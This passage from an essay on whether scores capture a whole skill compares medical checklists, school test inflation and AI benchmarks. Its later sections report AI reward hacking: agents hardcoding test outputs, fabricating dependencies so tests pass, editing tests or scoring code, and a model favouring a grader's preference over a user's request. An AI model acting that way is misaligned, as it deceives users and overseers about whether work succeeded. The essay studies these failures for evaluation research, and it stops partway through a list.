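One is random error, because unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Eight raters later watched videos of 22 residents, and their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for the correctness of decisions, 0.39 for timeliness and 0.50 for the overall mark. With reliabilities of 0.39 and 0.50, even two measures of the same skill would have an expected correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.39 × 0.50) if their errors were independent.

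The other is that the four emergencies differed in difficulty. Residents averaged 40 per cent on the checklist for a patient losing blood after an injury and at least 92 per cent on the other three, so much of the variation in checklist scores reflected which case a resident got. Their overall marks hardly differed between cases, so raters seem to have allowed for the difficulty. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.35 among residents who had the same case.

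The checklist probably did omit something, but the figure of 0.19 greatly exaggerates how much. Evaluators using this method should report the reliability of both measures and compare people on the same task. Because each resident handled only one emergency, the study also can't show whether either score would predict how a resident handles a different one.

The relationship between checklist scores and global ratings can vary within a single examination. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) reports on 93 Saudi medical students who took two examinations of ten stations each. Checklist scores accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in global ratings at one patient management station, but only 35 per cent at one physical examination station. Averaging over all the stations would hide those where the two measures disagree most, which are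 where an omission is easiest to find.

When two measures disagree, someone has to examine the performances that scored high on one and low on the other to find out which measure is faulty. Khan and Khan recommend that checklists decide who passes at stations with weak agreement, while Dankbaar and colleagues would replace checklists with broader ratings. A correlation alone does not justify either recommendation.

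### Using a held-out measure

When people train for a test, the most informative comparison is with a second test they haven't trained for. The training probably improved the wider skill if both scores rise, and probably didn't if only the first rises.

American schools provide the longest record of this kind of comparison. In the 1980s, many states and districts began judging schools by test scores, and the scores often rose. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) investigated whether pupils had really learnt more by studying a large, poor urban district that had changed its test. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

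The results are in grade equivalents. A score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade, and the national average for third-graders in spring is about 3.7.

| Year | Mathematics test | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, then in official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |
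| 1990 | Test C, converted to newer national norms | 3.7 |

On Test C, schools were about four months behind where they had been in 1986, although the official results alone made it look as if they had done worse when the test changed and then recovered. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the norms, the median score was six months lower on Test C than on Test B. The gap was similar among pupils who took both tests, and it was seven months on a third test that covered the same content as Test B with different kinds of question.

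Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Those pupils' scores differed from their official results by no more than a month, so neither low motivation nor memorised questions can easily explain the gap, although a benefit from practice could have hidden a small effect of both.

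In reading, though, the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B. *Source of Lake Wobegon* also objects that the study doesn't identify the district or the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts saw the study as politically risky, but without those names no one can repeat it.

Later comparisons used named tests, usually with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the benchmark. This federal test samples pupils in every state and has no consequences for their schools. Education Week (2008) reports Koretz's example of fourth-grade reading in Kentucky, where scores on the state test rose sharply between 1992 and 1994 while NAEP scores slipped slightly. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores rose over four years by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the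 state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* also found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests.

More recent gaps are smaller on average. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. State tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more improvement than NAEP. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because a state test should be more sensitive to what the state's schools teach.

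They also found that NAEP, the test used for comparison, measures change imprecisely. It tests only a sample of pupils, and its two-year changes had a reliability of just 0.49. The typical error in one state's measured change was 0.044 standard deviations, about the same size as the average gap. A single comparison therefore usually can't show that a particular state's test overstates progress, although hundreds of comparisons can show that state tests do so in general.

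Developers can build a held-out measure for coding agents more easily. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

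Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. Claude Code, one of the agents, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Large gaps were more common in larger programs. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

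An agent that exploited the visible tests would produce the same gap as one that tried to connect the features and failed. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is premature if the term implies exploitation. Weaker models had larger gaps, as would be expected if some of them lacked the ability to connect the features. In either case, the visible tests did not check whether the program worked as a whole.

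A held-out measure can't reveal an omission it shares with the original score. NAEP is still a written test, and neither the hidden nor the visible tests in SpecBench measure readability. A measure also stops being held out if developers keep choosing the agent that scores best on it.

### Optimising on purpose

An evaluator can also look for an omission by trying to exploit it. The evaluator lets an agent raise the score as high as it can in a test setting where mistakes are harmless, then inspects what the agent did.

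In SpecBench, one agent had to build a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line table that matched each test program to its correct output. Someone who reads the code can see the trick at once. In RubricArmor, one model similarly exploits a rubric by writing a bad answer that gets full marks.

More optimisation does not necessarily stop an agent from gaming its score. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden results as agents kept revising their programs. The typical gap never disappeared, and the worst gaps often grew. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with a search method that always kept the version with the best visible score.

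Reading everything an agent produces takes time, so researchers have designed settings that make exploitation easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text-based games so a program can record whenever an agent uses one. ImpossibleBench makes the tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is evidence of cheating, and researchers can calculate a cheating rate without reading any code.

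*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which describes ImpossibleBench, found a different problem in agents that install software projects. When a component was missing, an agent sometimes wrote a replacement, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it. Hidden tests might miss a replacement that behaves well enough, so evaluators may also need to monitor which files an agent creates.

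A mild version of the method works with people. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which some medical students expected to be scored with a checklist and others with a global rating. Those who expected the checklist asked many closed questions to gather information. They did better on the checklist and worse on the global rating than the other students. Their behaviour showed what the checklist left out, such as building a relationship with the patient.

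Planted loopholes show only whether an agent will use those loopholes. Letting an agent optimise a score freely can uncover unexpected loopholes, but only those that the agent finds and the inspector recognises as faults. A more capable agent might exploit an omission that today's agent can't.

### Watching the parts of a score

A total score can rise while one of its parts falls, as conciseness did in the rubric experiments by Xia and colleagues. An evaluator can look for this by recording each part separately during training. Improvement that comes mostly from the easiest parts is another warning sign.

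The same approach can work with school tests if their questions are partly predictable. Suppose a mathematics test uses the same formats for 30 of its 40 questions each year and changes the other ten. If pupils improve by 12 percentage points on the familiar questions and 2 on the new ones, the overall gain is 9.5 points, but most of it probably comes from practising the formats. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing more effective test based accountability* describes a project that planned to make such comparisons, and to build audit questions into the official test to identify schools with inflated results.

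That would solve a practical problem with NAEP, which has no results for individual schools. It would also require little extra testing, since everyone sits the test anyway. But sub-scores can reveal problems only in what the test or the added audit questions measure.

### Listening to experts who are uneasy

People who see the work every day may notice an omission before anyone can measure it. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey that asked teachers why Kentucky's scores had risen. The teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Their answers fitted the NAEP results, and a survey is far quicker than waiting for the next national assessment.

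An evaluator should ask experts for their opinions before revealing the score, and ask for examples of work that seems wrong. The testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" might have been harder to overrule if they had collected a dozen flattering answers from the model. Once an expert has identified a specific fault, somebody can check how common it is.

Unease can have causes other than an omission, though. Teachers who disliked the test had a reason to play down its results, and experts often object to anything unfamiliar. Experts can also be comfortable with work whose faults they can't see, as the maintainers were when they merged performance patches that made nothing faster. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a score is complete.

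### Studying failures after release

If the other methods miss an omission, it may eventually show up in accidents, complaints or work that somebody has to redo. An investigator can trace each failure to the part of the skill that was lacking, then ask whether the original score measured it. Mahmoud cites a review of Australian studies in which lapses in professionalism accounted for more of the injuries caused by hospital treatment than gaps in knowledge did. Medical schools test knowledge thoroughly but find professionalism difficult to assess.

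Examinations keep out many people who know too little, so the remaining failures tend to involve whatever the examinations didn't test. Failures are therefore useful for finding omissions, but a poor guide to how much weight each part of the skill should get. Failures of professionalism don't mean that professionalism matters more than knowledge, and an examiner who replaced the knowledge tests with tests of professionalism could expect more injuries from ignorance.

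The method uses real consequences, but it is slow, and somebody has already suffered the harm by the time it finds an omission. It took years of accident records to show that the Norwegian skid courses weren't helping. Records also miss failures that nobody recognises, such as bad advice that a user follows and never questions.

### An expert's judgement is also a proxy

Several of these methods use a holistic judgement to show that a narrower score is incomplete. But the judgement is also a measurement, and it can have the same faults as the score. For example, an examiner may rate an experienced physician highly because the physician seems confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

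Judgements also affect each other through the *halo effect*, in which one good impression makes the rest more favourable. In Mahmoud's study, one examiner at each station completed both a checklist and broader ratings of competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. The correlation between the two totals was 0.858. Examiners added up the checklist only after giving the ratings, but they used both forms while watching the same student. An examiner who has just ticked nearly every box may find it hard to give a low rating. Khan and Khan warn of the same effect. Some of the agreement is surely real, but this design can't show how much.

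Using more raters reduces random error. Dankbaar and colleagues estimated that four raters would give the overall mark a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for one. Adding raters does not help with an omission that they all share. If every rater watches the same 15-minute simulation, none of them will see whether the doctor follows up a test result the next day.

Extending the model T = R + O shows why shared omissions are hard to find. Suppose the target skill has three independent and equally variable parts: technique, communication and follow-up. The score measures only technique, without error, so its correlation with the whole skill is 0.58. If an expert judges technique and communication, the correlation between the score and the judgement is 0.71, and the evaluator has a reason to look further. If the expert notices only technique, the correlation is 1, and the comparison gives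 no sign that the score still omits communication and follow-up.

A second opinion is most useful when the judge has information that the score lacks. It helps if different people give the score and the judgement without seeing each other's results. Judges often get the best information when they have to rely on the work, for instance by extending a piece of code or treating a patient after another doctor has. Even a judge who doesn't use a rubric may not be independent of it, because they may share its author's habits. Similarly, the part of people's preferences that the score doesn't explain can reflect only qualities that those people noticed.

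No judgement is complete, so evaluators need methods that are likely to fail in different ways. *What counts as validity evidence?* (2014) lists the five kinds of evidence that assessment researchers normally expect: the test's content, how people respond to it, how its parts relate to each other, how it relates to other measures, and its consequences. The methods in the table cover all five.

| Method | Data needed | Blind spot | People or agents |
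|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping content | The scored items and a list of what the job involves | Parts nobody listed; whether a gap matters | Both, but most job lists describe human work |
| Comparing known groups | Scores from groups that clearly differ in skill | Omissions that don't change the groups' order | Mainly people; for agents, good work compared with damaged copies |
| Comparing two measures | Two scores for the same performances, with the reliability of each | Omissions that both measures share; which measure is at fault | Both |
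| Using a held-out measure | Results on a second test that nobody trained for | Omissions that both tests share; small effects if the second test is noisy | Both |
| Optimising on purpose | A safe test setting and someone to inspect the results | Exploits the agent doesn't find or the inspector doesn't recognise | Mainly agents; only mild versions suit people |
| Watching sub-scores | Separate results for each part over time | Parts with no sub-score | Both |
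| Listening to experts | Opinions and examples, collected before the experts see the score | Faults that experts can't see or have got used to | Both |
| Studying failures | Records of failures and their causes | Failures that nobody notices or reports | Both, but only after the harm |

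## Does the same score mean the same thing for a person and an agent?

Whether it matters that a test leaves out part of a skill can depend on who took the test. In November 2026, a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) reports that the model answered all 74 correctly and later estimated that it had taken less than five minutes.

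A university that admits a student with the same marks as an artificial agent can assume the student has many abilities that the exam never tests. The student can almost certainly find the lecture hall, count the chairs in it, and remember next week what the lecturer said today. Examiners don't test these abilities because almost everyone who could pass the exam has them.

Applicants have similar bodies and senses, and they have spent about twelve years at school doing many things that no exam recorded. People who do well on one cognitive test also tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that when people take a varied set of these tests, a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

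An agent with the same score as a person learned differently. Its developers trained it on huge amounts of text, often with images and practice tasks, so it may solve the hardest geometry question and still lack an ability that every human applicant has. An employer who estimates the unscored part of a skill from the scored part relies on the two being correlated, and the correlation found among people may not hold among agents.

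*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few questions can be enough to test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. A teacher can therefore rely on a *keystone* set, a small group of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, its correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

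To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and equally often when asked to edit one. The models did better at recognising examples, getting about 28 in every 100 wrong. The published failure rate for that task is 55 per cent because it uses a scale on which pure guessing counts as 100.

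The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. Many students memorise a definition and then misapply it, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a precise way to ask whether a test works alike in two populations. A common model of the score on one test item is

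score = intercept + loading × ability + error

An item's *intercept* is the average score of someone whose ability is zero. Its *loading* is the number of marks that each extra unit of ability adds. A test has measurement invariance if members of both populations who have the same ability have the same distribution of scores. In this model, each item must have the same intercept, loading and spread of errors in both populations.

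Suppose a question is worth 10 marks and ability runs from 0 to 10. One agent has seen the question in its training data and can reproduce enough of the published solution to earn three marks, whatever its ability. Another can reproduce the whole solution.

| Test taker | Intercept | Loading | Average score at ability 5 | Average score at ability 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 7 |
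| Agent that has memorised part of the answer | 4 | 0.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Agent that has memorised all of it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first agent, with an ability of 5, scores as well as the most able person. An evaluator who applied the human equation to its score of 7 would calculate an ability of (7 − 1) / 0.6 = 10, twice the true value. The second agent's score contains no information about its ability, because the loading is zero.

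A higher intercept spoils comparisons between agents and people, but not necessarily comparisons among agents. If every agent got the same three extra marks, a three-mark gap between two agents would still mean a gap of five units of ability, as it does among people. But agents usually differ in what their developers trained them on. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training in law could raise a model's average considerably, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general.

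Checking for invariance requires a sample from each population, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of agents would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals.

Even perfect invariance would not guarantee that leaving a skill out of a test is equally harmless for people and agents, because invariance concerns only the items on the test. For example, an exam might measure mathematical ability equally well in both groups. Nearly all the people who pass could also count the objects in a photograph, while some of the agents that pass could not. An evaluator who wants to infer counting ability from exam scores has to check separately that the two go together in agents.

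### Questionnaires about personality and attitudes

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving AI systems tests designed for humans. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and adjust test questions using answers from a defined group of people, so the scores have an established meaning only for that group.

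A model's score can look human by accident. On a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, human averages are often near the middle. Many tests pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 to both gets a 4 and a 2, so its average of 3 looks like an ordinary person's.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, gave 17 models established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, then compared the models' answers with their behaviour in practical tasks. To look for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women. To look for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to live in for users whose descriptions differed only in race.

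Some of the usual checks gave good results. Models with higher scores for sexism tended to have higher scores for racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. But the questionnaire scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low score for sexism, yet its letters for women used many words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a management job. The answers were also sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers reversed it, one small model kept the same answer on the sexism questionnaire only 19 per cent of the time. The study used only one practical task for each questionnaire, so a different task might have produced a better match.

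One possible explanation is that human ideas about personality don't fit models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and giving each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers were highly consistent and formed five traits, including caution and wordiness. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

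The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40. Unreliable human ratings can't explain the weak average, since those ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by other AI models. Borrowed human concepts are therefore not the only problem, and a questionnaire can be very reliable without predicting behaviour.

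These two studies are about personality and attitudes, so they provide little evidence about exams that test a skill. A questionnaire collects a model's descriptions of its own behaviour, while a mathematics exam requires the model to do mathematics. If the model solves the exam's equations without having memorised them, it can solve equations of that kind. How much else an evaluator can presume from the score is still uncertain.

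### Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others

An evaluator can presume something about the abilities a score leaves out, because abilities go together in models too. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks as of July 2026. Some entries were the same model set to reason for different lengths of time. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical in people.

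Zhu also held back each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the held-back scores. The typical error was still nearly half a standard deviation, which could easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

Other analyses give similar figures. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains.

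These shares are probably so high because the samples mix old and new models. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would be strongly correlated because all three increase with age, but those correlations would be little help to a coach choosing among ten-year-olds. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no reduction.

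Krakauer adds that models don't resemble a random sample of people. Developers design new models to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping data, and optimise them for known benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks may have little in common except that scores on all of them reflect the amount of computation used to train a model. Krakauer also found signs that the pattern was weakening. On one set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, which are far too few to establish a trend.

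A strong correlation across models also doesn't show how models compare with people. The scores in this example are invented.

| Test taker | Mathematics exam | Counting objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 90 | 60 |
| Model C | 100 | 70 |
| Person | 80 | 98 |

Among the models, the correlation is 1, so an evaluator could predict a fourth model's counting score from its mathematics score. But Model A counts far worse than a person with the same exam result. Part of a skill can predict the rest among agents, provided that somebody has first measured both parts in other agents. Zhu's analysis therefore does not establish that any of its 12 benchmarks predicts how well a model interprets images. It left out the leaderboard's only test with images because too few models had a score on it.

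### Easy questions, asked more than once

Some of the clearest remaining differences between people and models are in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with four closely related versions.

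On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The stricter main score gives credit only if a model gets all four versions right across repeated attempts. They averaged 85.8 per cent on it, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five reached 100 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough, so their problem was mostly inconsistency rather than a complete lack of the ability.

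Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main faults as misjudging position or direction (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Visual errors were common partly because 58 per cent of the questions include an image. But giving the models more time to reason also helped much less with images than with text.

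Random slips explain part of the drop from about 97 to 86 per cent. A person who got 3 per cent of questions wrong at random would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids that bias because it checked that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions and did not take model performance into account. It also found consistent weaknesses in models.

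Small error rates matter more when an agent works alone. If it gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish a 25-step task without an error only 47 per cent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues could measure consistency directly because a model can attempt the same question many times without remembering the earlier attempts. It also doesn't get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. A person who sees a question twice may remember it or have thought about it in between, so examiners have to use similar questions and can't be sure they are equally hard.

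Asking each question several times can distinguish agents that score the same on an ordinary exam. Suppose two agents each average 50 correct answers on an exam of 100 questions. One always solves the same 50, while the other has an even chance of solving any question.

| Agent | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in four | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 50 | 50 |
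| Erratic | 50 | 94 | 6 |

The erratic agent is more useful when somebody can pick out a correct answer from several, as with a proof that a computer can check. The steady agent is safer when nobody will check its work and the manager knows which tasks it can do.

*CogGym* (2026) found that repeated runs of one model vary much less than the answers of different people, so running a model ten times is not like testing ten people. A model can also answer a repeated question consistently and still contradict itself. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93 per cent of the time, but gave contradictory answers to opposing personality statements about 21 per cent of the time. Both figures were higher than for people. Repeating a question word for word would therefore miss some inconsistencies, which is a good reason for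 an exam to include several versions of each question.

### The limits of a hand

Spectators of contests between people also take the players' physical limits for granted. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and direct them in real time with a mouse and keyboard. When one professional beats another, spectators can credit much of the win to strategy, because both players are limited by what human hands can do.

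In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind announced that its agent AlphaStar had beaten each of two professional players five games to nil. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents. But an average can hide bursts of speed that no person could match. An agent that makes 100 precise clicks during a five-second fight and 180 in the rest of the minute still averages 280. Critics objected that AlphaStar won some battles by controlling its units with superhuman speed and precision. It could also see the whole visible map at once, while a person has to move a camera around.

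Later that year, DeepMind limited a new version to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it use a camera view. The agent still ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's official ladder. That result was much better evidence of strategy, although the limits didn't make the agent misclick as people do.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes *competence*, the knowledge underlying an ability, from *performance*, the behaviour an observer can see. A machine and a person may perform differently because their competence differs, or only because of superficial constraints on how they can show it. Firestone argues that a fair comparison has to equalise those constraints. A researcher can place human limits on the machine, place the machine's limits on people, or give each a task suited to it.

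The constraints can be unfair to either side. AlphaStar's early matches put people at a disadvantage. A program is at a disadvantage when it must label every picture from a fixed list, because it can't reply that a picture is meaningless static. People who had to use the same list might give some equally strange answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide what a language model can do.

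Researchers can also be unfair to machines by comparing them with an exaggerated idea of human competence, a bias the philosopher Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who compared the 86 per cent on Humanity's First Exam with an imagined human score of 100 would risk this mistake. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that most people can answer, but each person would not necessarily answer every version correctly every time.

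The test with the Korean entrance exam shows how easily performance can differ from competence. The free version of Perplexity, another AI tool, answered 71 of the 74 questions correctly. It left two blank, one with a chart and one with a graph, because it could not reliably extract the pictures from the exam file. When Claude read the same file, the formulas came through as garbled text, so it turned the pages into images and read those. Perplexity's two blanks are poor evidence about its mathematics or English, but they are a failure for a company that needs an agent to read charts in its files.

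## How do people and agents respond to being scored?

How far learners shift their behaviour towards what a score rewards depends on how many scored attempts they get, what else motivates them, and how much they know about what the scorer wants. People and agents differ in all three, but the differences are not clear-cut.

### Paying people for quantity

The multitask model doesn't predict how much effort a bonus for measured work will draw away from the rest of the job. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues studied this in Chinese factories, with 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. They offered workers a bonus based on how much they produced, and also measured the quality of the work. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

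The effect depended on how the factory already paid workers. Those on a flat wage produced much more, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Those who already earned a piece rate (a fixed amount per item) produced only slightly more, with no change in quality, probably because they had already shifted most of the effort they were willing to shift from quality to quantity. Someone who tested the bonus only on piece-rate workers would have concluded that paying for quantity doesn't harm quality.

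In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) found the opposite, that piece rates in their experiments could raise both quantity and quality compared with a fixed wage. Their explanation is that workers didn't know how closely the employer could check their work. An employer who pays by the piece seems likely to be counting, and perhaps inspecting, so workers took more care. If so, the effect should fade once workers discover that nobody inspects their work.

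Experiments with teachers have also had mixed results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a randomised trial in Kenya that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results and penalised them when pupils missed the exams. More pupils sat the exams, and scores rose, but only on the exams that counted towards the rewards. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework.

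In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) report real gains in India. After two years, pupils in schools where teachers were offered bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. They also did better in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus, so the teachers apparently hadn't neglected those subjects. Some test questions required pupils to understand an idea and not just repeat a procedure, which may have made narrow drilling less worthwhile. But the two trials differed in many other ways, so the tests may not explain why their results differed.

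### Professional pride

Most workers care about something besides the bonus. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 sets of results covering more than 212,000 people. Interest in the work predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity. These findings are mostly correlations, and doing good work may lead people to enjoy it. Still, they suggest why a bonus for quantity doesn't always ruin quality.

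Stronger evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which began publishing report cards on its heart surgeons' results. The report cards showed surgeons how they compared with their colleagues. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) found that surgeons' response to this information was four times as large as their response to the patients and income they stood to gain or lose.

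However, professional pride limits the harm of leaving something out of a score only if people take pride in the part left out. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied report cards in Pennsylvania and New York and found that doctors and hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. Overall, outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. A surgeon who takes pride in a low death rate has a reason to operate better, but also to turn away patients who are likely to die.

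### A million attempts

A factory worker on a bonus scheme gets a few weeks of feedback, while reinforcement learning can score an agent's attempts far more often. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes a model attempting each task hundreds of times while a program checks only the final answer. Training therefore reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work when both reach the right answer.

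Suppose each attempt at a task carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way to fool the checker. A person who makes 50 attempts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. An agent that makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks will find it about 100 times, and each success makes the agent a little more likely to use the trick again.

Training pushes an agent toward cheating most strongly on tasks it can't do honestly. Suppose training compares the reward for each of 16 attempts with the group's average, as rubric-based training does, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If only the attempt that cheats passes, the average is 1/16, and the cheating attempt scores 0.94 above it. If the other 15 pass honestly, the average is 1 and the cheating attempt gains nothing. Broken or impossible tasks therefore harm training, because the agent can earn a reward on them only by cheating.

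People partly make up for having fewer attempts by sharing what they find. A teacher can learn which questions come up every year from a colleague's old exam papers. People can also respond to a score before making any attempts, if somebody tells them how it works. The medical students who expected a checklist, for instance, asked more closed questions.

### Does an agent know only its reward?

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and can often describe the intended task well. They therefore fit less well with the common claim that people understand what a scorer wants, whereas an agent has only its reward to guide it. The claim fits Sony's racing agent fairly well, because that agent learnt from scratch and nobody could explain sportsmanship to it.

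METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. When asked, the models could recognise that the user didn't want this, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the cheating.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a scoring function. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a stated rationale doesn't prove that a model has recognised its shortcut as cheating.

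It is hard to tell whether a model follows its grader or the user's intention, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. In a test reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and gave an even number.

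Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. Striking transcripts don't show how common it is. Researchers also can't measure it just by putting a grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks they want to see.

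They therefore changed what the model believed before testing it:

1. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which, for example, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another.
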